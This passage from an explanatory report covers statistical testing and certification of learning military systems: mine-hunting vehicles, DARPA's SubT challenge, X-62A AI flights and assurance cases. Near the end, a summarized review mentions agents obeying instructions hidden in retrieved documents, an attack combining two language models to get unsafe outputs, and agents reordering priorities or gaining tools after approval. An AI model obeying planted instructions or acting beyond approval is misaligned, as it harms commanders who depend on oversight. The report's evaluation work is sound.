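- **Poor communications:** Robots had to get their reports back to the entrance, and some dropped radio relays along the way.

Eight teams brought robots to the final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Two of them, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, tied on 23 points. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that CERBERUS received the $2 million prize because it had scored its last point earlier, with more than a minute left. CSIRO scored its last point with less than 30 seconds left. A difference that small in a single run is no evidence that one system is more reliable.

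The scores also combine the work of robots and people. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that seven of Team MARBLE's 18 points came from robot camera images that the human supervisor examined. The supervisor also intervened manually five times, and communications were easier than the team had expected. With a weaker radio link, the same robots might have scored as few as 11 points.

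*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* compares robots working with and without a human operator in 16 later missions based on the challenge. Teams with an operator found more objects and covered more ground, although the results were similar in routine conditions. A military trial should therefore report the operator's contribution separately and repeat some runs with the operator's link cut.

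For military use, the scores are good evidence that robots can explore and map an unfamiliar place under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that a tunnel is safe. Even the winners failed to score 17 of the 40 objects, and the total does not show whether their robots passed those objects or never reached them. Testers can tell which happened by recording the area covered, which *NeBula* (2021) lists among the competition's interim measures. An error of 5 metres may be acceptable when looking for a survivor but not when avoiding an explosive. The objects did not move, and nobody set traps, jammed the radios or tried to deceive the sensors. One-hour runs also can't show what a system would learn or forget over several weeks.

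### A three-site trial for the underwater vehicle

A navy could also test its mine-hunting vehicle on an unknown course. All three sites in this plan lie inside the declared operating envelope, so poor performance at any of them counts against the vehicle.

| Site | Conditions | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy bay | Weak currents, few rocks | Sonar recordings and the positions of half the dummies |
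| Estuary | Sand with some rock, tidal currents, layers of fresh and salt water | Sonar recordings and the positions of half the dummies |
| Rocky coast | Boulders, kelp, marine life | Nothing until scoring is complete |

1. An independent team surveys each site and lays the dummies at randomly chosen positions, some of them several months early so that they can sink in and gather growth. Every site gets mine designs that the developer knows and one that it has never seen.
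2. The vehicle works in the bay and then the estuary, with learning switched on. Testers save its parameters and memory after each site and check for forgetting.
3. Three versions of the system search the rocky coast. One is the release as approved, one has learned at the other two sites but can't learn further, and one continues to learn. The testers vary the order of the runs so that tides and weather do not favour one version.
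4. Half the runs allow contact with the support ship and half do not. On every run, the team measures the current and the speed of sound at several depths. Acoustic beacons that the vehicle cannot use record its true position.
5. Testers score each site and mine design separately, and calculate the hours needed and the mines left as in the earlier mine search.

Using both known and new designs at every site separates the effect of the place from that of the object. Suppose the approved release finds these shares of the dummies:

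| Mine design | Sandy bay | Rocky coast |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | 92% | 74% |
| New | 80% | 50% |

The new site lowers the detection rate for known designs by 18 percentage points, and the new design lowers the rate in the bay by 12. Someone who tested the two changes separately and added the losses would predict a rate of 62% for a new design on the rocky coast, but the rate there is 50%. The number of dummies needed to confirm such a difference has to be calculated separately.

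A detector faces a harder test at a site left out of its training data than on later recordings from a familiar site. *Spectral-YOLOv13* compared the two using underwater photographs of coral. Its model scored 53.8% at one reef with ordinary training, 52.1% when tested on later dates at that reef, and 48.2% when the reef was left out of training. Sonar may behave differently, but the Polish missions also suggest that a detector's results on familiar data poorly predict its results elsewhere.

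A trial at one withheld site can reveal a serious weakness but can't establish how well the vehicle would do at most other sites. The 13 wrecks in Lake Huron show how misleading one lucky choice of site could be. If the budget allows, a navy would probably learn more from short trials at several withheld sites than from a long trial at one.

After scoring, the navy can give the developer half the recordings from the rocky coast to retrain the model, then test it on dummies from the other half. This would show how much training on local data helps. The next version would then need a new withheld site, because the developer would have seen data from this one.

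## Designing trials and calculating how much evidence is needed

The three-site plan compares known and new mine designs in different waters, so its main results fit into a small table, but a full list of test conditions would be far too long. If 15 factors, such as depth, current, seabed and mine type, can each take four values, they form more than a billion combinations, and a navy might manage a few hundred trials at sea. The test team has to choose trials that let it draw conclusions about the untested combinations, then work out how strong a claim the results support.

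In September 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office began working with a group of universities, led by Virginia Tech, on test methods for weapons "built to change over time". The group's first report, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), describes a survey of more than 200 papers on testing AI. The papers mostly concerned what the armed forces would call developmental testing, so operational testers have few published methods to copy.

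### Choosing among a billion combinations

In a designed experiment, the team varies several factors at once, in a pattern that lets it separate their effects afterwards. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations. This half-size design uses four of them:

| Trial | Seabed | Current | Mine design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sand | Weak | New |
| 2 | Sand | Strong | Known |
| 3 | Rock | Weak | Known |
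| 4 | Rock | Strong | New |

Two trials are on sand and two on rock, and each pair includes both currents and both mine designs. The team can therefore compare the seabeds fairly with half the trials. The drawback is aliasing, meaning that some effects look the same in the results. Suppose the vehicle fails only where rock and a strong current occur together. Trial 4 is then the only failure, and the new mine design looks as harmful as the rock or the current, although it had no effect.

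Combined effects also take many more trials to confirm. In the three-site example, the detection rate was 18 percentage points lower on the rocky coast than in the sandy bay for known designs, and 30 points lower for new ones. A team needs about 65 passes at each site to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point drop for known designs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 370 passes for each of the four combinations of site and design type, nearly 1,500 altogether, to confirm that the drop is 12 points larger for new designs. Few navies could run that many passes at sea, so testers should look for combined effects in recorded sonar or simulation first.

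The four trials in the table also form a covering array, in which every pair of values, such as rock with a known design, occurs at least once. Covering arrays stay small as the list of factors grows. The 15 four-valued factors have 1,680 pairs of values, but each trial contains 105 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair. One trial per pair is enough if a bad combination always causes a failure. If it causes a failure one time in five, a single trial has an 80% chance of missing it.

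Test coverage depends on listing the right factors, but engineers often can't say which conditions matter to a learned model. The Virginia Tech group's second report, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), describes an experiment to identify them. The team trained 31 models to detect aircraft in satellite images, leaving one condition, such as a type of landscape or an hour of the day, out of each model's training data. If a model does worse on images with the missing condition, testers know they have to vary that condition in trials.

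Image resolution, landscape and hour of the day significantly affected all three of the team's scores, while season affected only recall. As a control, the team also attached a random label to the images. Leaving out values of that label made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the method detects real effects. However, the method requires a separate model for each omitted condition, and the number of models becomes unmanageable once testers also omit combinations of conditions. The report suggests using covering arrays to choose which combinations to omit. A navy would also have to repeat the tests from time to time, since a classifier retrained on rocky seabeds may become less affected by rock and more affected by something else.

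### Searching for failures

In an adaptive search, testers use each result to choose the next trial, whereas a covering array fixes every trial in advance. If the vehicle misses a mine on gravel at a shallow viewing angle, they try slightly different angles and coarser gravel, and soon map the conditions in which it performs badly. This is an efficient way to find faults for engineers to repair. If the system learns, testers should run the search on a copy, as they do with probes.

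A search that concentrates trials where failures are likely can record a much higher failure rate than the vehicle would have in service. Suppose 1% of service conditions are difficult, and the vehicle fails half the time in those conditions and 1% of the time elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.5%. A search that spends 80 of its 100 trials in the difficult conditions would record about 40 failures, or 40%.

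Testers can correct for this by weighting each trial by how common its conditions are in service, divided by how common they were in the search. A failure in the difficult region counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0125, and a failure elsewhere as 0.99 ÷ 0.2 = 4.95. On average the weighted total is 1.5 failures per 100 trials, which is correct. But a single failure among the 20 ordinary trials would raise the estimate by about five percentage points, so the estimate is very unstable. Testers also need to know the true proportions of the conditions, and the correction can't make up for conditions the search never tried. A team that needs a failure rate should run a separate set of trials, with conditions drawn at random in the proportions it expects in service.

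### Checking a simulator against live runs

An adaptive search may need thousands of trials, so most of them have to be simulated. The team then needs live runs to find out how far it can trust the simulator. The team should choose simulated runs at random to repeat live, and record the simulator's prediction for each one beforehand so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the result.

Suppose the simulator predicts success in 97% of 10,000 runs. The team repeats 30 of these runs at sea. The simulator predicted 29 successes, but the vehicle succeeds in 25. The simulator therefore overestimated success by 4 runs in 30, or about 13 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 runs is about 84%. With 30 live runs, the correction has a standard error of about 6 points, and simulating another million runs would not reduce that error.

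*Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman and Wach, 2023) extends this idea to a chain from simulation through a prototype to the fielded system. Suppose a prototype detects 80% of mines, and the fielded vehicle detects 95% of the mines that the prototype detects and 50% of those it misses. The fielded vehicle's detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. Cheap trials of the prototype alone can establish the 80%, but the other two figures require trials with both vehicles and may change when engineers retrain either one.

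Freeman and Wach also propose that testers would need fewer trials if they had access to the model, and fewer still if they also had its training data and learning algorithm. If they are right, a programme office could compare the price of data rights with the price of the trials they save. The paper provides a theoretical basis for this comparison but does not measure any saving.

### The zero-failure rule

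The simplest calculation of how much evidence is enough applies when a system passes every trial in a random set. Let R be the reliability that the navy wants to claim, meaning the probability of success in one trial. If the true reliability were exactly R, the system would pass n trials in a row with probability Rⁿ, and if it were lower, the probability would be smaller. Let C be the confidence the navy wants. An inadequate system should have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing, so

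Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability claimed, at 90% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |

Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 90% confidence takes 2,302 trials without a failure. The 90% confidence means that a system below the required reliability would pass the test at most one time in ten, not that a particular vehicle that passes has a 90% chance of being reliable enough.

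The rule protects the navy from bad systems but often rejects good ones. A vehicle with a true reliability of 98% has only a 40% chance of passing 45 trials without a failure. If the team allows one failure, it needs 77 trials to support the same claim of 95% reliability, and the good vehicle's chance of passing rises to 54%. Testers must make that choice before the trials start, because allowing a failure only after seeing one reduces their confidence below 90%.

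### How learning breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes that the system does not change, that the trials are independent and that the trial conditions represent those in service. Even an ordinary vehicle meets these assumptions only approximately, and a system that learns can violate all three.

Suppose the vehicle succeeds 99% of the time in its first 30 trials, then learns the wrong lesson from some boulders and succeeds only 87% of the time in the last 15. Its average reliability is 95%, and its chance of passing all 45 trials is about 9%. The rule therefore still works for the average, as it does whenever reliability changes from trial to trial but the trials are otherwise independent. However, the vehicle is only 87% reliable when the trials end, and the navy would be accepting it mostly on evidence from an earlier, more reliable version.

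Trials may not be independent even if the vehicle doesn't learn. If a team makes 45 passes over nine dummies, five over each, and the vehicle always gets the same result for the same dummy, the team effectively has nine trials. Nine successes support a reliability of only 77%. Learning also links trials, because one misleading echo on the first day can affect every later decision. Resetting the vehicle before each trial would restore independence but remove the learning that the team wants to test.

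Trial conditions may represent service at the start but stop doing so as the vehicle adapts to the range. After a week in one bay, the vehicle may have learned to recognise the local rocks, the usual currents and perhaps the dummies. Its successes there, though good evidence of how it performs in that bay, are weak evidence of how it would perform in another. If the vehicle chooses its own route, it may also learn to favour easy ground, which would change the mix of conditions that the team planned.

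For these reasons, testers have to measure separately how reliable one frozen version is and how reliably the learning process produces good versions. They can use the zero-failure rule for the first if they freeze a copy and test it somewhere it has not learned. For the second, each complete learning history counts as one trial. To claim with 90% confidence that at least 90% of histories produce an acceptable classifier, the navy needs 22 separate histories, all with acceptable results. If it checks each final classifier with 45 trials, it must run 990 trials in total, before allowing for mistakes in the individual checks.

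A team could do most of this ashore by playing sonar recordings to 22 copies of the vehicle's software, in a different order for each copy. If the fleet's vehicles will each start from a separate training run, the copies should too. If engineers retrain a model ashore and issue one version to the whole fleet, testing that version is enough to approve it. Variation between training runs still matters for planning, because a team that has trained only one good model does not know how often the process will produce a bad one.

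### Reusing results from earlier versions

Few navies could run 45 new sea trials for every release, and the old results are seldom worthless. The simplest way to reuse them is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one:

effective evidence = new trials + a × old trials

The discount factor a ranges from 0, where the old version's results don't count, to 1, where they count in full, as if the two versions were identical. If version 1 passed 45 trials and a is 0.3, the old successes count as 13.5 trials. Version 2 then needs 32 new successes at sea, rather than 45, to support the 95% claim.

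The saving depends entirely on a. The last column below shows what the new trials alone would support if the old results proved worthless.

| a | New successes needed | Reliability supported by new trials alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 77% |

Mistakenly setting the discount *a* to 0.3 does little harm here, but mistakenly setting it to 0.8 could result in a poor classifier being used at sea. A programme office short of time has a reason to prefer a high value, so testers should use data to justify the value of *a* and fix it before the new trials begin.

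One justification comes from how much earlier releases differed. Let τ be the typical change in the success rate from one version to the next, expressed as a standard deviation, and let p be the success rate and n the number of old trials. The old trials estimate the old version's rate with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the change of version adds τ². The number of new trials that would give the same precision is a × n, where

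a = 1 ÷ [1 + nτ² ÷ p(1 − p)]

With 45 old trials, a success rate of 95% and a typical change of 5 percentage points between releases, a is 0.30. If the typical change is 2 points, a is 0.73, and if it is 10 points, a is 0.10. The formula is rough because a rate of 95% has more room to fall than to rise. A navy with only four or five past releases also can't estimate τ well.

The formula also shows that a should fall as the number of old trials grows. If the team kept a at 0.3, then 1,000 old successes would count as 300 new ones, which is enough to make the 99% claim for a new version without testing it. With a typical change of 5 percentage points, the old trials should never count as more than 19 new ones, however many there are.

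Freeman and Wach use a related method that can also handle failures. The testers start with a guess at the success rate and weight it as if it came from a chosen number of earlier trials. Suppose they guess 40%, give the guess a weight of 10 trials and then see 14 successes in 20 new trials. Their new estimate is (4 + 14) ÷ (10 + 20), or 60%. With a weight of 100, it would be 45%, although the vehicle succeeded in 70% of the new trials. A heavily weighted guess can therefore hide an improvement or, if it is too optimistic, a decline.

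The Acquisition Innovation Research Center compared several such methods on reliability data from developmental and operational tests of the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles. Combining the data helped, but the results depended on careful assumptions. Its report recommends giving earlier results less weight when the system or its environment changes. Because the Stryker is conventional equipment, the comparison supports the statistical methods but does not show how much less weight earlier results should get after a classifier is retrained.

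Testers may need to give laboratory results less weight even if nobody has retrained the model, because the version on the vehicle may not be the one they tested. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a vehicle's computer, or convert it to run on different software. According to the same report, both steps can change performance, and testers find it hard to distinguish acceptable differences from serious errors.

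Discounting old failures requires more caution than discounting old successes. If version 1 missed a mine beside a wreck, a discount factor of 0.3 would count that miss as less than a third of a failure, even though version 2 may have the same weakness. Repeating every failed test with the new version takes little effort and shows whether the fault is still there.

### Reliability growth models

A reliability growth model uses the trend across versions instead of a discount. In the widely used Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is λt^β, and a β below 1 means that failures are becoming rarer. Suppose a vehicle has failed 10 times by hour 100 and 20 times by hour 400. Then λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The failure rate at hour 400 is λβt^(β − 1), or 0.025 per hour, which is one failure every 40 hours. The average over the whole period is one every 20 hours, so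 ignoring the trend would make the vehicle look half as reliable as it now is.

This works well when engineers find faults and repair them one at a time, because a stronger bracket on the sonar does not weaken the propeller. But retraining can fix one fault and cause another, as when version 2 of the classifier improved over rock and got worse over sand. A vehicle that learns online might also improve for weeks and then lose an ability in a day, which a smooth curve cannot represent.

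Testers can check whether a growth model suits their system by fitting it to the first few releases and predicting the reliability of the next one before testing it. If the predictions are good, the model makes better use of the old data than a fixed discount, which ignores the direction of change. If they are bad, discounting is safer. Either way, a team should not claim a reliability for a version that does not yet exist, because the trend may not continue.

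### Repeated attempts and worn-out test data

Frequent retraining gives a system many chances to pass. Suppose a navy requires 95% reliability and tests for it by demanding 45 successes in a row. If a version fails, engineers retrain it and restart the test. A version with a true reliability of 94% has about a 6% chance of passing. After ten such versions, there is a 47% chance that at least one has passed, although none met the requirement. To keep the overall risk of a false pass below 10% across ten attempts, the navy could demand 99% confidence for each version, which takes 90 trials instead of 45. The test report should at least state how many versions failed before one passed.

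Test data lose value for a similar reason. Suppose ten candidate classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer scores them on the same 200 sonar images. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 93% by luck. With 100 candidates, the best will score about 95%. This happens even if the developer never sees the images, as long as it learns the scores and keeps the classifier with the highest one.

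A set of images that developers have never seen, as Manual 5000.101 requires, is therefore fully independent only for the first score that testers report. If testers report only a pass or a fail, the set loses its independence more slowly, because developers learn less from each result. Testers can also divide their images into sealed sets and open a new one for each major release. With 3,000 images they could make ten sets of 300, but the standard error of a 95% score would rise from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Because one set may be harder than another, testers should also run the previous release on the new set so that they can compare the two releases.

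If a vehicle learns at sea, the team can test a copy on recorded images so that the vehicle itself doesn't learn from them. For each live trial, the team must put the dummies in new positions and, if possible, use new dummies, which makes every later test more expensive.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force and DARPA faced most of these problems in the air. Their X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights with agents from four developers, against simulated opponents and from varied starting positions. The team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. Because the X-62A was available, the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more.

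The agents had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that engineers added one before the live flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the programme's teams usually move from software simulation to simulation with real hardware, and then to flight.

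Engineers changed the agents throughout the flight tests. An official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the flights took place in three periods and that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. They loaded some new versions from laptops beside the aircraft and others after take-off, and pilots switched between agents in flight to compare them. Although people made these changes rather than the agents learning online, testers faced the same difficulty of accumulating evidence about a system that kept changing.

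Several safety measures made these changes acceptable. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. Software limits, called safety trips, kept the aircraft within permitted speeds and manoeuvres and helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft. When the X-62A began to fly against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, the team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones before flying the two aircraft nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

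Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. Officials also said that the agents broke none of the training rules, which include safe distances and limits on behaviour. The public record shows that learned agents could fly these manoeuvres safely under supervision, but not whether they fought well, because the outcomes of the fights are secret.

The accounts also disagree on some details. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, whereas DefenseScoop (2024) dates them from December 2022 to September 2023. According to the magazine, the programme manager said that pilots never had to take control during the preparatory flights either. That is hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's account, mentioned earlier, of test pilots switching off a DARPA dogfighting program in response to many of its manoeuvres. The two accounts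 may refer to different flights or to different reasons for switching the agent off. A published log of every disengagement and its cause would resolve this discrepancy.

If one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without an intervention, the zero-failure rule would support a reliability of about 90% per flight. But the team produced new versions almost every day, so a given version may have flown only once or twice. One successful flight supports a reliability of 10%, and two support 32%. Each flight contained many test points, so the team learned much more than it would have from a single pass-or-fail result per flight, but points flown minutes apart with the same agent are not independent.

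The evidence is stronger for safety arrangements that stayed the same throughout, because every flight tested them, whichever agent was in control. This is a practical advantage of runtime assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a safety monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. Human pilots flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to push it past its limits, and the monitor passed all 14 test points.

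Fourteen successes would support a reliability of about 85% if they were a random sample of ordinary flying, but the team chose combinations of limits and the pilots attacked them. The true reliability in ordinary flight may well be higher, but the trials can't show by how much. To claim 99%, the team would need another 230 successes in randomly chosen conditions, and most of those successes would have to come from simulation.

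In April 2026, agents flying the aircraft with live data from an infrared sensor completed 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. If no attempts failed and the results were independent, 27 successes would support a reliability of 92%. If results within each flight were strongly correlated, for instance because haze affected the sensor all day, the evidence would be closer to eight trials, which would support 75%. D'Urso does not give the number of intercepts attempted, so neither figure is a safe estimate.

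Using more aircraft would shorten a trial. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes a programme called VENOM, in which agents began to fly other modified F-16s in July 2026 while pilots in the cockpit monitored them. Flights in June had checked that the new equipment worked. The Air Force planned to convert six aircraft. If each flew once a day with the same frozen agent, the six could complete 45 flights in eight days. A single aircraft would need more than six weeks, and the developers would probably have replaced the agent by then.

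## Deciding whether the evidence supports fielding

Even 45 successful flights with one frozen agent would support a claim only about that agent in the conditions it flew in. An official deciding whether to field a system needs to know which claims the results support, and why. An assurance case sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

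*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed this structure for military systems that learn. The evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs about the design, how engineers developed the system, and its service record in similar conditions. The argument explains why evidence from one test article, in one set of conditions, supports a claim about the system in service. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* takes a similar approach from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used the term "warrant" for the reason that connects evidence to a claim.

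The Department of Defense recommends splitting a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also recommends listing "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence, and answering each one.

### A case for the underwater vehicle

Suppose a programme office claims that its mine-hunting vehicle "classifies contacts reliably". Its evidence is a trial in which the classifier correctly labelled dummy mines on 180 of 200 passes. The results are genuine but do not support the claim. The overall accuracy of 90% combines 96% over sand with 72% over rock. Every pass went over a dummy mine, so the trial did not measure how often the vehicle flags harmless objects. Engineers have since retrained the classifier, and its alarm threshold changes at sea, so the results may not hold for the vehicle in service. The claim also gives no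 error rate that a later trial could contradict.

The office could support a narrower claim, such as this invented one:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 3 of the classifier, confirmed by a digital fingerprint before launch |
| Conditions | Sandy seabed, 10 to 30 metres deep, current under one knot |
| Objects | Five listed types of mine, lying on the seabed |
| Learning limits | Alarm threshold between 0.40 and 0.60; sonar calibration within 1 decibel of the factory setting; contact map empty at launch |
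| Error rate | Flags at least 90% of the mines and raises at most 2.5 false alarms per square kilometre |
| Expiry | 31 May, or earlier if the classifier, the sonar or the known mine types change |

The team tests the detection rate by laying dummy mines in 65 separate placements, chosen at random within the stated conditions. It holds the threshold at 0.60, the least sensitive setting allowed, and the vehicle misses three of the mines. This result supports the claimed detection rate with 90% confidence, and the vehicle should detect at least as many mines at every other permitted setting. For false alarms, the team uses 0.40, the most sensitive setting, and counts 40 in 20 square kilometres. If false alarms occur at random, that count supports a rate below 2.5 per square kilometre, also with 90% confidence.

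The contact map is one defeater, because the vehicle might skip a mine laid beside a known oil drum. Requiring an empty map removes this danger but makes searches slower. Another defeater is the sonar calibration, which can move up to 3 decibels from the factory setting and change the images that the classifier receives. Unlike the threshold, it has no obvious worst setting, so the office limits the claim to 1 decibel, the range that occurred in the trials. A reviewer who looked only at the 65 results would have missed this gap.

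A third defeater is that dummies may not return the same echoes as real mines. Testers can compare the echoes with recordings of real mines, but some doubt will remain, and it is hard to express as a percentage. The 90% confidence accounts only for chance variation in the trial results. The Department of Defense lists the difficulty of calculating overall confidence among the drawbacks of assurance cases, along with their complexity and the time they take.

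The claim also depends on the software that keeps the threshold within its limits. Tate and colleagues describe a Boeing 787 fault that shows why such software needs its own tests. Engineers had made a check on transponder data alignment part of the aircraft's error handling. They set no standard for the new function and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Testers could feed the underwater vehicle false second-pass images and check that the threshold stops at 0.60.

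The expiry date depends on the conditions of the trials. Evidence from trials held in February and March, for example, becomes weaker in summer, when warmer surface water changes how sound travels. The case should also name the person responsible for watching for events that would end the claim early.

A crew that has to search a rocky channel cannot rely on a claim this narrow, however urgent the search. The office can add a claim for rock later, but only after new trials.

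### A review of testing for AI agents

Ulysse Richard and five colleagues examined how well such arguments hold up for AI agents in command and control. Their paper, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, came after the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The network's agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

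To find out what testing could establish, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers should examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions that the methods make about the test article, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

The review excludes classical machine learning, including most sonar classifiers, so its findings do not automatically apply to vehicles and satellites that learn. The last column below gives a separate assessment of how far each problem applies to them.

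| Assumption | Why agents weaken it | Does the problem affect learning vehicles and satellites? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together their own sequences of actions | Partly. A classifier has few possible outputs, but its failures may be scattered through the envelope |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents choose which sources to consult | Partly. A vehicle can choose where to look |
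| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Agents can gain tools and subagents after approval | Rarely. Most sensors and links are fixed at delivery |
| Repeated trials are independent | Small early differences affect every later step | Yes, while learning is on |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version | Yes |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents can reorder their priorities | Rarely. An update rule usually has a fixed goal, although it may be a poor one |
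| Results for the parts predict the whole | Agents interpret one another's free text | Partly. Vehicles and satellites can also interact in unexpected ways |
| A person can supervise and intervene | Agents may act faster than people can check | Yes, especially during long gaps in contact |

The problem of outdated evidence applies most directly here. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent tracks ships and passes its picture from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside real observations, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. The underwater vehicle's contact map has the same problem when it lists a drum as harmless based on an old guess.

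Other findings are specific to language models. An agent may obey instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document it retrieves, a risk that does not arise with sonar echoes because they contain no text. Agents that hand over work in ordinary language can also misread one another. In one experiment the paper cites, an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone had complied in less than 3% of attempts. Teams of vehicles also need to be tested in combination, but these percentages cannot be applied to them.

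Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that an assurance case for agents might need to support. Three concern whether testers can define the agent's role, recognise a bad plan even when its final answer looks acceptable, and block dangerous actions before they happen. Three more concern whether testers can distinguish change from normal variation, find its cause and correct it in time. The other four concern teams of agents, including whether testers can trace a failure to its origin. They leave human supervision for later research because evaluating it requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the system's performance.

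The weakest part of the case for fielding is the argument from test results to behaviour in service. A team can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave the same way once fielded. The documented methods do not support broad claims about a whole agent system, although they may support narrower ones as they mature.

This is a reasonable inference, but Richard and colleagues did not test it on a real system. They worked out the effect on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, so they can't say how large the resulting errors would be. The documents they used are public and come mostly from American, British and NATO sources. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers may use methods that nobody has written down. They found the dozen experts they interviewed through their own contacts.

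### Certifying one task at a time

Narrow claims suit gradual fielding. In task-based certification, an authority approves a system for one task at a time, much as an instructor does with a trainee. The Department of Defense recommends breaking a complex mission into subtasks, testing the system on each in realistic scenarios, and withholding approval for any subtask where the evidence is too weak.

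Tate and colleagues compare this with a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles and requires a separate test for a bus or motorcycle. They describe a reconnaissance drone that has the most trouble in high winds and near tall obstacles. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences could allow stronger winds or tall obstacles, but not both, and only the last would allow general use.

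The mine-hunting vehicle might first record images while sailors label every contact. The navy could then let it label contacts on sand, within the narrow claim, and later let it choose which contacts need a second pass. Permission to declare a channel clear would come last, if at all, because nobody may notice a missed mine until a ship hits it.

Tate and colleagues suggest looking for consistently appropriate responses to unforeseen situations, as instructors do with trainees. However, a few good responses from a machine are weaker evidence than the same number from a person. A driving examiner can infer a good deal about other roads from a half-hour test, since someone who copes with a busy junction will usually cope with a quiet one, but a classifier that works at a depth of 20 metres may still fail at 15.

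Learning a new task can also damage a model's old skills far more severely than a sailor's. If engineers retrain a vehicle certified for ten tasks to do an eleventh, testers have to check all eleven. Tate and colleagues recommend periodic recertification for systems that learn, and suggest that the test phase for such systems may never end. Unlike a driving licence, one certificate can cover a hundred identical vehicles, but it stops covering them once each vehicle starts learning separately.

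Standards written for people may not apply to AI systems either. The Department of Defense suggests using them as a baseline but warns that they may not exist or be relevant. In announcing its report *Lessons in Learning*, CNAS (2025) pointed out that crewed systems benefit from human intuition, training and communication, whereas engineers have to program autonomous ones in advance to work together. Two vehicles that were certified individually might both search the same strip of seabed and leave the next one unsearched, a mistake that two sailors would soon correct by radio.

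### How much evidence to demand

The National Academies committee asked what level of testing is necessary and sufficient over the life of an AI system, and expected the answer to differ considerably from the one for conventional equipment. People disagree about the answer mainly because they weigh the harm from delay against the harm from failure differently.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, says in its AI strategy that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. The board could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101, which is department policy, but not the operational tests that Congress requires. Air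 University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the secretary as saying that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

The strategy doesn't estimate either risk. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is partly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of mission impact. But it doesn't call for any measure of reliability, and a system can spread quickly before anyone knows how often it fails.

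CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) gives more weight to the consequences of failure. Its 22 recommendations, agreed by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, include a precautionary principle. Until states have more experience with military AI, they should respond to disputed or unknown effects with "caution, pause, and review". The agreement is notable because experts from rival countries reached it, after nearly two years, but it binds no government. It also leaves open how long a pause should last when the equipment already in use is failing.

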